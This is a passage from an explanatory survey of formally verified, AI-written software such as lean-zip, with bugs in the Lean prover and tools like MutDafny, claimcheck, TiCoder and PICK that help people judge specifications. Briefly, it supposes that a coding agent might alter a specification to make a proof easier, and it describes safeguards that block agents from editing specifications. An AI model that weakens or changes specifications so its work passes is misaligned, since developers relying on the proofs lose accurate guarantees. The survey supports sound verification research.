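AI agents wrote both the code and the proofs of lean-zip, the Lean version of the zlib compression library. In a March 2026 talk, de Moura presented the result with the words "Not tested. Proved. For every possible input." The main theorem that de Moura had published a month earlier was more limited:

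decompress(compress(data, level)) = data, if the data is smaller than 1,024³ bytes

The limit is about one gigabyte. De Moura attributed it to the way the AI had built the proof and expected such limits to disappear as AI systems and tools improved.

The equation is easy to read but is a weak specification on its own. Two functions that returned their input unchanged would satisfy it without compressing anything. In lean-zip, the existing zlib tests helped rule this out.

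kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attempt to break lean-zip in April 2026. A Claude agent used *fuzzing*, which runs a program on huge numbers of altered inputs to see whether any of them cause a failure. Before starting, the post's author removed the theorems and documentation, in case an agent that knew the code was verified gave up too early. Over about 19 hours, 16 fuzzers ran the program more than 105 million times.

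They found no memory errors in the verified code, but there were two flaws outside it:

- *The Lean runtime.* This is the supporting code, written in C++, that every compiled Lean program uses. When a program asked it for an enormous block of memory, the calculation of the size overflowed. The runtime then reserved about 23 bytes and allowed the program to write far more. The flaw affected every version of Lean up to that time.
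- *The archive parser.* This part of lean-zip reads the headers of ZIP files, and it had no theorems at all. A file of 156 bytes could state that its contents took up several exabytes, and lean-zip would run out of memory and crash while trying to make room for them.

Commenters objected to the post's title in the Hacker News discussion *Lean proved this program correct; then I found a bug* (bumbledraven, 2026). Several pointed out that nobody had found an error in the proven code. To refute the theorem, the fuzzers would have had to find an input that changed after being compressed and decompressed. Another commenter noted that the theorem covers only data that lean-zip has compressed, although a real program also receives files from strangers. The runtime flaw did not refute the proof either, because the kernel that checks proofs is separate from the memory code used to run the program.

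These objections are right, and the post makes the same distinction near its end. Fuzzing supported the verified part, finding no memory errors there in 105 million attempts. But anyone who installs lean-zip gets the parser and the runtime along with the proven functions, and a parser crash is just as inconvenient for them even if it contradicts no theorem.

Even a careful writer can lose track of which code has been verified. The post describes the code left for the experiment as "purely the verified code" and includes ZIP archive handling in it, but later reports that the archive parser has no theorems. This may be only loose wording, but the author is an expert who was examining what the proofs covered, and readers who see only the word "verified" have much less information.

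Lean-zip shows that a program can have serious flaws even when a theorem about its machine-generated code is true. No one has studied its users, so it is unknown whether anyone installed it because they believed every part was proven.

### Flaws in the checking tools

People who trust a proof also trust the software that checked it. In September 2026, the security company Trail of Bits reported a flaw that made Lean appear to accept a very short "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem. The company's *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* explains that a text-handling function gave different results in Lean's logic and in compiled code. This contradiction was enough to prove anything. Lean's developers merged a fix for the associated memory problem about three hours after the report and removed the remaining mismatch within five days.

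Trail of Bits stresses that this was not a flaw in the kernel. The false proof depended on trusting compiled code, and Lean's standard command for listing a proof's assumptions showed this extra assumption. A user who looked only at the check marks would have missed that warning and seen a finished proof.

A separate flaw two months earlier did affect the kernel. De Moura's *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026) describes a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem, that someone had produced with AI assistance. The kernel accepted it, as did a slightly outdated version of an independent checker, which had an unrelated bug. Lean's developers proposed a fix within an hour of the formal report.

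Lean's developers have since made checking more robust. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes a single command that rechecks a project with several independent kernels. Claude wrote one of these kernels under close human supervision and proved it consistent, assuming the set theory behind the proof is consistent. Bugs in the compiler or runtime could still cause errors, so the developers added a version in Rust.

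Provers do have bugs, but these are a poor reason to distrust ordinary proofs. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) reports not having seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless explicitly asked to. According to Computer Things, prover bugs are much rarer than other causes of failure in verified code. A better checker also does not fix a weak specification.

### Describing the verification boundary

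A more precise label would at least give users a chance to trust the right parts. In each of these examples, a short phrase left out something that a user would need to know:

| Short description | What it leaves out |
|---|---|
| libcrux "has been formally verified" | Some modules had no proofs, and the build accepted others without checking them |
| lean-zip is proved "for every possible input" | The theorem had a size limit, and the parser and runtime were outside the proof |
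| A mathematics paper comes with Lean code | The code may not state the paper's main theorem |

The last row refers to OpenAI's release of 722 AI-written mathematics papers in October 2026. Xena reports that, of the 290 results that came with Lean code, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed that the code did. Readers who assumed so were right that Lean had checked some code, but wrong to think the check covered the main theorem.

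Kobeissi compares libcrux with Amazon's verified cryptographic library and finds the same types of failure at the boundary in both. But the projects differ in how well they document what they have proved, whether they rerun the proofs automatically whenever the code changes, and how clearly they explain the scope of those proofs to users. Rerunning the proofs matters because a code change can make an accurate status page wrong.

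Developers can also state the limits of a verified result when they report it. *ProofStudio* (Nagashima, 2026) describes a project in which Anthropic and a company called Theorem used Claude to prove that 239 entry points in 123 open-source libraries do not crash. The proofs depend on stated assumptions about how the programs run and on limits on input size. Anthropic also acknowledges in its report that its specifications and its models of the machine may be inadequate. "Does not crash, under these assumptions" is less impressive than "verified", but users can see from it that the libraries could still return wrong answers.

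Stating a verified result precisely requires a full list of assumptions, which is long and technical. Bhargavan admits being tempted to simplify when addressing a larger audience. Well before AI agents wrote proofs, Murray and van Oorschot (2018) asked in *BP* what security proofs deliver to the people who use the software, and with what side effects.

Nobody has tested whether more precise labels change what users do. An experiment could take a library with an unverified parser, describe it to one group of developers as "formally verified" and to another with a list of what the proofs cover, then ask both groups which parts they would test before using it. If only the first group left out the parser, that would be direct evidence that the label had changed their reliance. If the second group also left it out because they hadn't read the list closely, better documentation alone would not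 be enough.

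## Ways to help people check a specification

A precise list of what a proof covers shows people which specifications to read, but they still have to judge them. Plain-English comments did not make Kaufman and colleagues' participants better at judging specifications. Most other aids give people something easier to judge than a formula, such as a single input and its result, or a wrong program that satisfies the specification.

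### Tests that should pass and tests that should fail

A *specification oracle* is an independent source of right answers that a tool can use to judge a specification. Tests are the simplest kind. The developer chooses an input i and lists the set O of results that would be right for it. The verifier then checks the precondition P and the postcondition Q against this list, without looking at the code. A specification passes if:

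P(i) is true, and every result r for which Q(i, r) is true belongs to O

A precondition P that excludes an ordinary input i fails because P(i) is false. A weak postcondition fails because it allows a result outside O, the set of correct results for that input. For example, in a search for 3 in [3, 2, 1, 3], O contains the indices 0 and 3, so a postcondition that also allows -7 fails.

A postcondition that is too strong can still pass the ordinary test. For example, one that requires the first occurrence allows only 0, which belongs to O. Faria and colleagues therefore also wanted "the result is 0" and "the result is 3" to fail. If a specification does not guarantee 0, it must allow some other result, and the ordinary test leaves only 3. By the same reasoning, if it does not guarantee 3, it must allow 0. Together, the tests require the specification to allow exactly 0 and 3.

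Tests that should fail can check preconditions too, for example by calling binary search with the unsorted array [2, 1]. These tests are less reliable than ordinary ones because an assertion can also fail when the solver lacks a hint, so an over-strong specification could go undetected.

To find out what tests add to a verifier, Faria and colleagues examined 165 failed attempts by Claude Opus 4.5, leaving out syntax errors and time-outs. Seven of them would have counted as successes without the tests, because the code verified despite a weak or missing postcondition. The model had access to the tests while it wrote the specifications, which probably kept it from writing more weak ones.

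The ordinary tests still missed four faults in the final specifications for the 110 programs. One postcondition was too strong, and three preconditions were weaker than the comments required. The researchers found these faults by comparing the specifications with experts' versions. Tests that should fail then exposed all four, and Claude corrected each one after receiving the error message. Such tests therefore work when somebody already suspects the fault, but a developer without an expert's version might not think of the right one.

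The developer's main job is to list *every* right result. If the developer wrote "a search for 3 returns 0" as an ordinary test, the correct specification would fail because it also allows other positions, and a model trying to repair it could add a clause requiring the first occurrence. The expected results also have to come from the requirement, not from running the code. In the growing-diamond puzzle, a test that order 1 has one cell would expose the faulty formula, which gives 5. If the test were generated by running the faulty program, its expected result would be 5 and it would miss the error.

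Nobody has measured how much tests improve people's judgement of specifications, since all seven students who tried the Dafny AI Assistant had them.

### Wrong programs that still verify

A test helps only if somebody thinks of a revealing input. *Mutation testing* instead makes small changes to the code or its outputs and checks whether the specification rules them out. *Spec-Harness* changes outputs, while *MutDafny* (Amaral, Mendes and Campos, 2025) changes the code in 40 ways, such as replacing one arithmetic operator with another or deleting a statement. If a changed program, called a *mutant*, still verifies, the specification may be weak.

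One of their programs collects the elements that two arrays share. Like the "correct" postcondition for "common", its specification doesn't require the program to return all of them. Deleting the lines that add elements leaves a program that always returns an empty list, and this mutant still verifies. Lahiri describes a specification that has the same fault, although expert reviewers had labelled it "strong".

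Amaral and colleagues tried MutDafny on 794 programs, and one person inspected a sample of the surviving mutants:

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Mutants generated | 118,458 |
| Mutants that still verified | 30,459 |
| Of these, in routines with a postcondition | 11,035 |
| Inspected by hand, from 24 files | 284 |
| Revealed a weak specification | 77 |
| Behaved exactly like the original program | 157 |
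| Undecided | 50 |

The 77 revealing mutants came from just five weak specifications. More than half of the inspected mutants were harmless. For example, in a loop that counts up from 0 to n, "continue while i < n" and "continue while i ≠ n" have the same effect. The inspection took eight hours, and at this rate inspecting all 11,035 mutants would take about 310. Amaral and colleagues expect developers to check new code as they write it, which would spread out the work.

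A follow-up tool, described in *DafnyCert* (Silva, Amaral and colleagues, 2026), avoids most of this inspection. It runs each surviving mutant and the original program on the same inputs and reports a weakness only if the results differ. One example is a routine that calculates how many rungs to add to a ladder so that no step exceeds a given distance. Its postcondition requires only that the answer is not negative, so a mutant that always returns 0 also verifies. For a ladder with a single rung at height 463 and a maximum step of 1, the original returns 462 and the mutant returns 0. A developer can see the problem from these two results without reading a formula.

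Replacing a routine's whole body with a default result, as in that mutant, takes little work and is a good change to try first. In Silva and colleagues' sample of 404 routines with weaknesses that their mutants could expose, this change exposed 73% of them while accounting for only 0.6% of the mutants.

DafnyCert also tries to prove that a specification is not weak. It has Dafny call the routine twice with the same input and prove, from the specification alone, that both calls return the same result. To detect vacuous specifications, it also has Dafny try to prove "false" from the same assumptions, which should be impossible if some input meets the precondition. The tool automatically determined whether the specification was weak for 91.3% of 3,910 routines. In one benchmark, 19 of the 185 of these specifications that people had labelled strong allowed more than one result for the same input.

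A specification that allows more than one result is not always faulty, however. Silva and colleagues call a specification strong only if it allows exactly one result for every valid input. By that definition, the correct specification for linear search is weak, because it allows a search for 3 to return either position 0 or position 3, and the over-strong version is strong. The developer still has to decide whether both positions are acceptable, but the counterexample makes that decision easier.

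The label "strong" can also mislead. The faulty diamond formula allows exactly one result for each order, so it would count as strong even though the result is wrong. Silva and colleagues found one specification in the human-labelled benchmark that allowed exactly one behaviour, but not the one in the task description. Neither study tested whether developers interpret the tools' results correctly.

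### Translating a specification back into English

*Back-translation* checks a specification against the English requirement, which mutation tools don't do because they compare the specification only with altered programs. The tool claimcheck takes a requirement and a Dafny lemma that someone claims covers it. One language model translates the lemma into English without seeing the requirement, so it can't simply repeat what the lemma is supposed to mean. A second model then compares the translation with the requirement and confirms or disputes the claim. In *New open tool*, fernanda writes that the aim is to narrow the gap between the guarantees developers claim and the ones they intended.

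The developers tested claimcheck on 36 pairs of requirements and lemmas, eight of which they had deliberately made wrong. Their results appear on Socket's *claimcheck* page, part of a catalogue of software packages. The last row of this table adds a simple baseline for comparison:

| Method | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|
| Two models, with the requirement hidden from the first | 104 of 108 over three runs (96.3%) |
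| One model, told to translate first and then compare | 31 of 36 (86.1%) |
| Claude Code, with everything visible from the start | 25 of 36 (69.4%) |
| Confirming every claim without checking | 28 of 36 (77.8%) |

Claude Code did worse than a tool that confirmed everything. The two-model version did much better, but its accuracy isn't enough to work out how many wrong lemmas it missed. Over the three runs, it had 24 chances to catch a wrong lemma and made four errors in total. It therefore missed between none and one in six of the wrong lemmas, depending on how many errors were false alarms. The versions also used different models and numbers of requests, so hiding the requirement may not explain the whole difference.

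An example from a later version shows how a back-translation can give people false reassurance. Socket's *lemmascript-claimcheck* page describes a routine, "clamp", which should move a number x into the range from lo to hi. The English contract adds that the result never falls outside the range. The formal postcondition requires only that the result be between lo and hi, and the page lists clamp as its example of a faithful contract. But a routine that always returned lo would satisfy the postcondition. For x = 5 and a range from 0 to 10, it would return 0, although most people would expect clamp to leave 5 unchanged.

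"The result lies between lo and hi" accurately translates the postcondition and matches the contract's second half almost word for word, so a reader could easily miss that "clamps x" requires more. Kaufman and colleagues' participants faced a similar problem when comments left out a condition.

A dispute is more useful to the user than a confirmation. According to Socket, when claimcheck disputes a claim, the coding agent has instructions to show the user the discrepancy and its type, such as a weakened postcondition, and to suggest a fix for the user to approve. A confirmation gives the user no specific difference to examine and may discourage them from reading the formula. The evaluation measured the tool's verdicts but not how users acted on them, so it is unknown whether users accept fewer faulty specifications with the tool.

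In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett translate a formula into English, translate the English into a new formula, and use a formal tool to check whether the two formulas are equivalent. This catches meaning lost in translation. It would miss a misreading in the original formula that survived both translations, so equivalence is evidence that the formula is faithful, but not proof.

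### Asking people about particular cases

*Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (Liu, Parthasarathy and Murali, 2026) combines back-translation with a question for the user. Its tool, Monty, has a model write several candidate assertions for a Java method. Monty translates each one back into English and scores how well its clauses match the original request. It then runs tests to find the best-scoring candidate that the code satisfies and the best-scoring one that it does not. Keeping both matters because the code may be wrong, and keeping only assertions that the code satisfies would favour those that reflect its errors.

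In one example, the request is that an element inserted into a list ends up at the chosen position. One candidate received a perfect score for its back-translation but crashed when the inserted element was null, Java's marker for a missing value. Monty would prompt the user about that case.

Liu and colleagues tested Monty on 541 tasks. With a fairly small model, the share of correct answers rose from 75% to 91.6% on one set of tasks and from 64% to 85% on another. But software that knew the right answer simulated the user, and real people would sometimes answer wrongly.

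Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-Based Test-Driven Interactive Code Generation*, did test this approach on people, though with Python code rather than formal specifications. Their tool, TiCoder, generates several programs and several tests. It asks the user whether a test is right, then discards the programs that disagree with the answer. To choose the first question, it scores each test as follows:

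score = size of the smaller group / size of the larger group

A test divides the programs into two groups, those that pass it and those that fail it. With five programs, a test that two pass and three fail scores 2/3, and a test that all five pass scores 0. A high score means either answer will eliminate many programs.

Fifteen programmers, nine of them from academia, each did three tasks. Each task was to find the one correct program among five, where the wrong ones were real mistakes by GPT-3.5. They did one task without questions, one with two yes-or-no questions about tests, and one with two questions that required them to supply the result.

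| | No questions | Yes-or-no questions | User supplies the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 40% | 84% | 64% |
| Average time | 328 seconds | 284 seconds | 254 seconds |
| Workload, out of 100 | 45 | 28 | 30 |
| Confidence, out of 20 | 13.5 | 15.9 | 15.9 |

The gain in accuracy from yes-or-no questions was statistically significant (p = 0.001), but the smaller gain from asking people to supply the results was not. Both kinds of question significantly reduced workload, and neither significantly changed people's confidence or the time they took. People were equally confident with both kinds, although they were right less often when they had to supply the results.

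One task was to find the smallest missing number in a sorted list, counting from 0. For [1, 2, 4, 6], the answer is 0. Everyone who saw a test with that result agreed with it, but half of those who had to supply the result wrote 3. Fakhoury and colleagues caution that people might also have accepted a test that wrongly proposed 3. In another task, however, both proposed tests were wrong, and everyone who saw them rejected them.

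The study made the task easier than real work, because the five programs always included a correct one and the researchers chose tests that would each eliminate at least one wrong program. Part of the benefit may have come from having fewer programs left to read. But the experiment measured whether people made better decisions, which the evaluations of MutDafny, DafnyCert, claimcheck and Monty did not.

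A few questions may be enough. In a simulation where every question was answered correctly, asking one yes-or-no question raised GPT-4's success rate on a set of Python tasks from 67% to 82%, and asking four more raised it only to 84%.

The same method can choose between specifications. Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, in *Eventually, Understanding*, describe PICK, which does this for linear temporal logic. One request is that a red light should be on at exactly one moment, not necessarily the first. PICK looks for sequences that one candidate formula accepts and another rejects, then asks a person whether each sequence fits the request. Two of the candidates differ like this:

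| Sequence | "On now, and eventually off for good" | "Off until it comes on, then off for good from the next moment" | Fits the request? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off, on, then off forever | Rejects | Accepts | Yes |
| On, on, then off forever | Accepts | Rejects | No |

Someone who has never seen temporal logic can answer the last column, and both answers favour the second formula. In Prasad and colleagues' user study, people with almost no knowledge of the notation classified a median of 13 sequences when choosing among nine candidate formulas, 10 when choosing among seven, and 8 when choosing among three. The candidates were formulas that people had written in earlier studies of misunderstandings. These figures measure effort, not how often people ended up with the right formula.

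Eight questions is a lot for three candidates, since two well-chosen questions could separate them if every answer were right. PICK also creates variants of formulas that reflect common misunderstandings, which may account for some of the extra questions. The variants are useful because a tool that only compares candidates cannot expose a fault they all share. For example, if every candidate for linear search allowed -7, no question would mention -7.

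PICK can also report a problem when users' answers rule out every candidate, so they do not need to notice for themselves that all the candidates are wrong. People who choose by reading alone can miss this, as most did with the patterns for calendar dates.

### Independent review and declared assumptions

A reviewer can search a specification for faults that nobody anticipated when choosing questions and tests. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, 2026) describes AI agents that write programs to check the answers of solvers such as Z3. A person states what each program is for and reviews its specification, but nobody reads the generated code or proofs. Other agents review the specification by looking for counterexamples, and each counterexample becomes a permanent test. Software then blocks the agents that write the code from editing the specification.

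One specification defines the meaning of a language that Verus uses to prepare queries for Z3. An automatic validator relied on this specification to check Verus's translation. Four of six independent reviews found faults in the specification, although the validator had reported full success every time. In the fourth review, the reviewer built an input that two parts of the system interpreted differently, and the system certified a false result.

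The agents' own tests were also weak. For another component, which reads formulas from files, a reviewer made 18 targeted changes to the code. The original tests missed 15 of them, including one that confused "greater than" with "greater than or equal to". The agents needed 101 new tests to catch all 18.

The reviewers had not written the work they reviewed, but all the agents were Claude models and could share blind spots. Shared blind spots matter more when a reviewer approves a specification than when it finds a fault, because anyone can check a counterexample, while an approval means only that the reviewer didn't find one. Asking a reviewer for a wrong program that would verify, or a right one that would not, gives the developer something to check.

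Philipp's system also attaches a *trust manifest* to each result, which lists every unproved assumption, every unverified component the result depends on, and the reason for accepting each. A tool compares the listed assumptions with the code and reports an error if they differ. It would have flagged the "assume" statements left in Antoneac and colleagues' linked list unless someone had listed them in the manifest.

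A manifest cannot show whether an assumption is reasonable or a specification is right. Philipp acknowledges that a wrong specification can pass review and become locked. A person still judges the intent, and Philipp did not test how well people do this or whether they read the manifests.

### How the aids compare

| Aid | Faults it can catch | What people have to do | Evidence from users |
|---|---|---|---|
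| Tests that should pass | Weak or misled postconditions, over-strong preconditions | List every right result for each chosen input | Seven students used them, without a comparison group |
| Tests that should fail | Over-strong postconditions, weak preconditions | Think of guarantees the specification should not make | None |
| Mutation testing | Weak postconditions | Inspect mutants, or decide whether two different results are both acceptable | One person's inspection of 284 mutants |
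| Back-translation | Differences between the English and the formula | Examine disputes and approve fixes | None |
| Questions about cases | Faults that some candidates have and others lack | Classify a few cases, or about a dozen | 15 programmers judging code, and beginners choosing temporal formulas |
| Review with counterexamples | Any fault that a reviewer can demonstrate | Judge the intent and check the counterexamples | One project, mostly with AI reviewers |
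| Trust manifest | Undeclared assumptions | Decide whether each declared assumption is acceptable | None |

Mutation testing complements tests because it can supply cases that developers would not have thought of. Suppose a tool reports that the specification for linear search allows a search for 3 to return either 0 or 3, and the developer replies that both are fine. The tool could save that answer as one test that should pass and two that should fail. If an agent later added a clause requiring the first occurrence to make another proof easier, these tests would probably expose the change without anyone rereading the specification.

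A wrong answer would be saved for just as long. If the developer replied that only 0 was acceptable, the test would reject every correct version from then on. TiCoder has the same weakness, because one wrong answer can eliminate the only correct program. Fakhoury and colleagues therefore recommend letting people skip a question when they are unsure.
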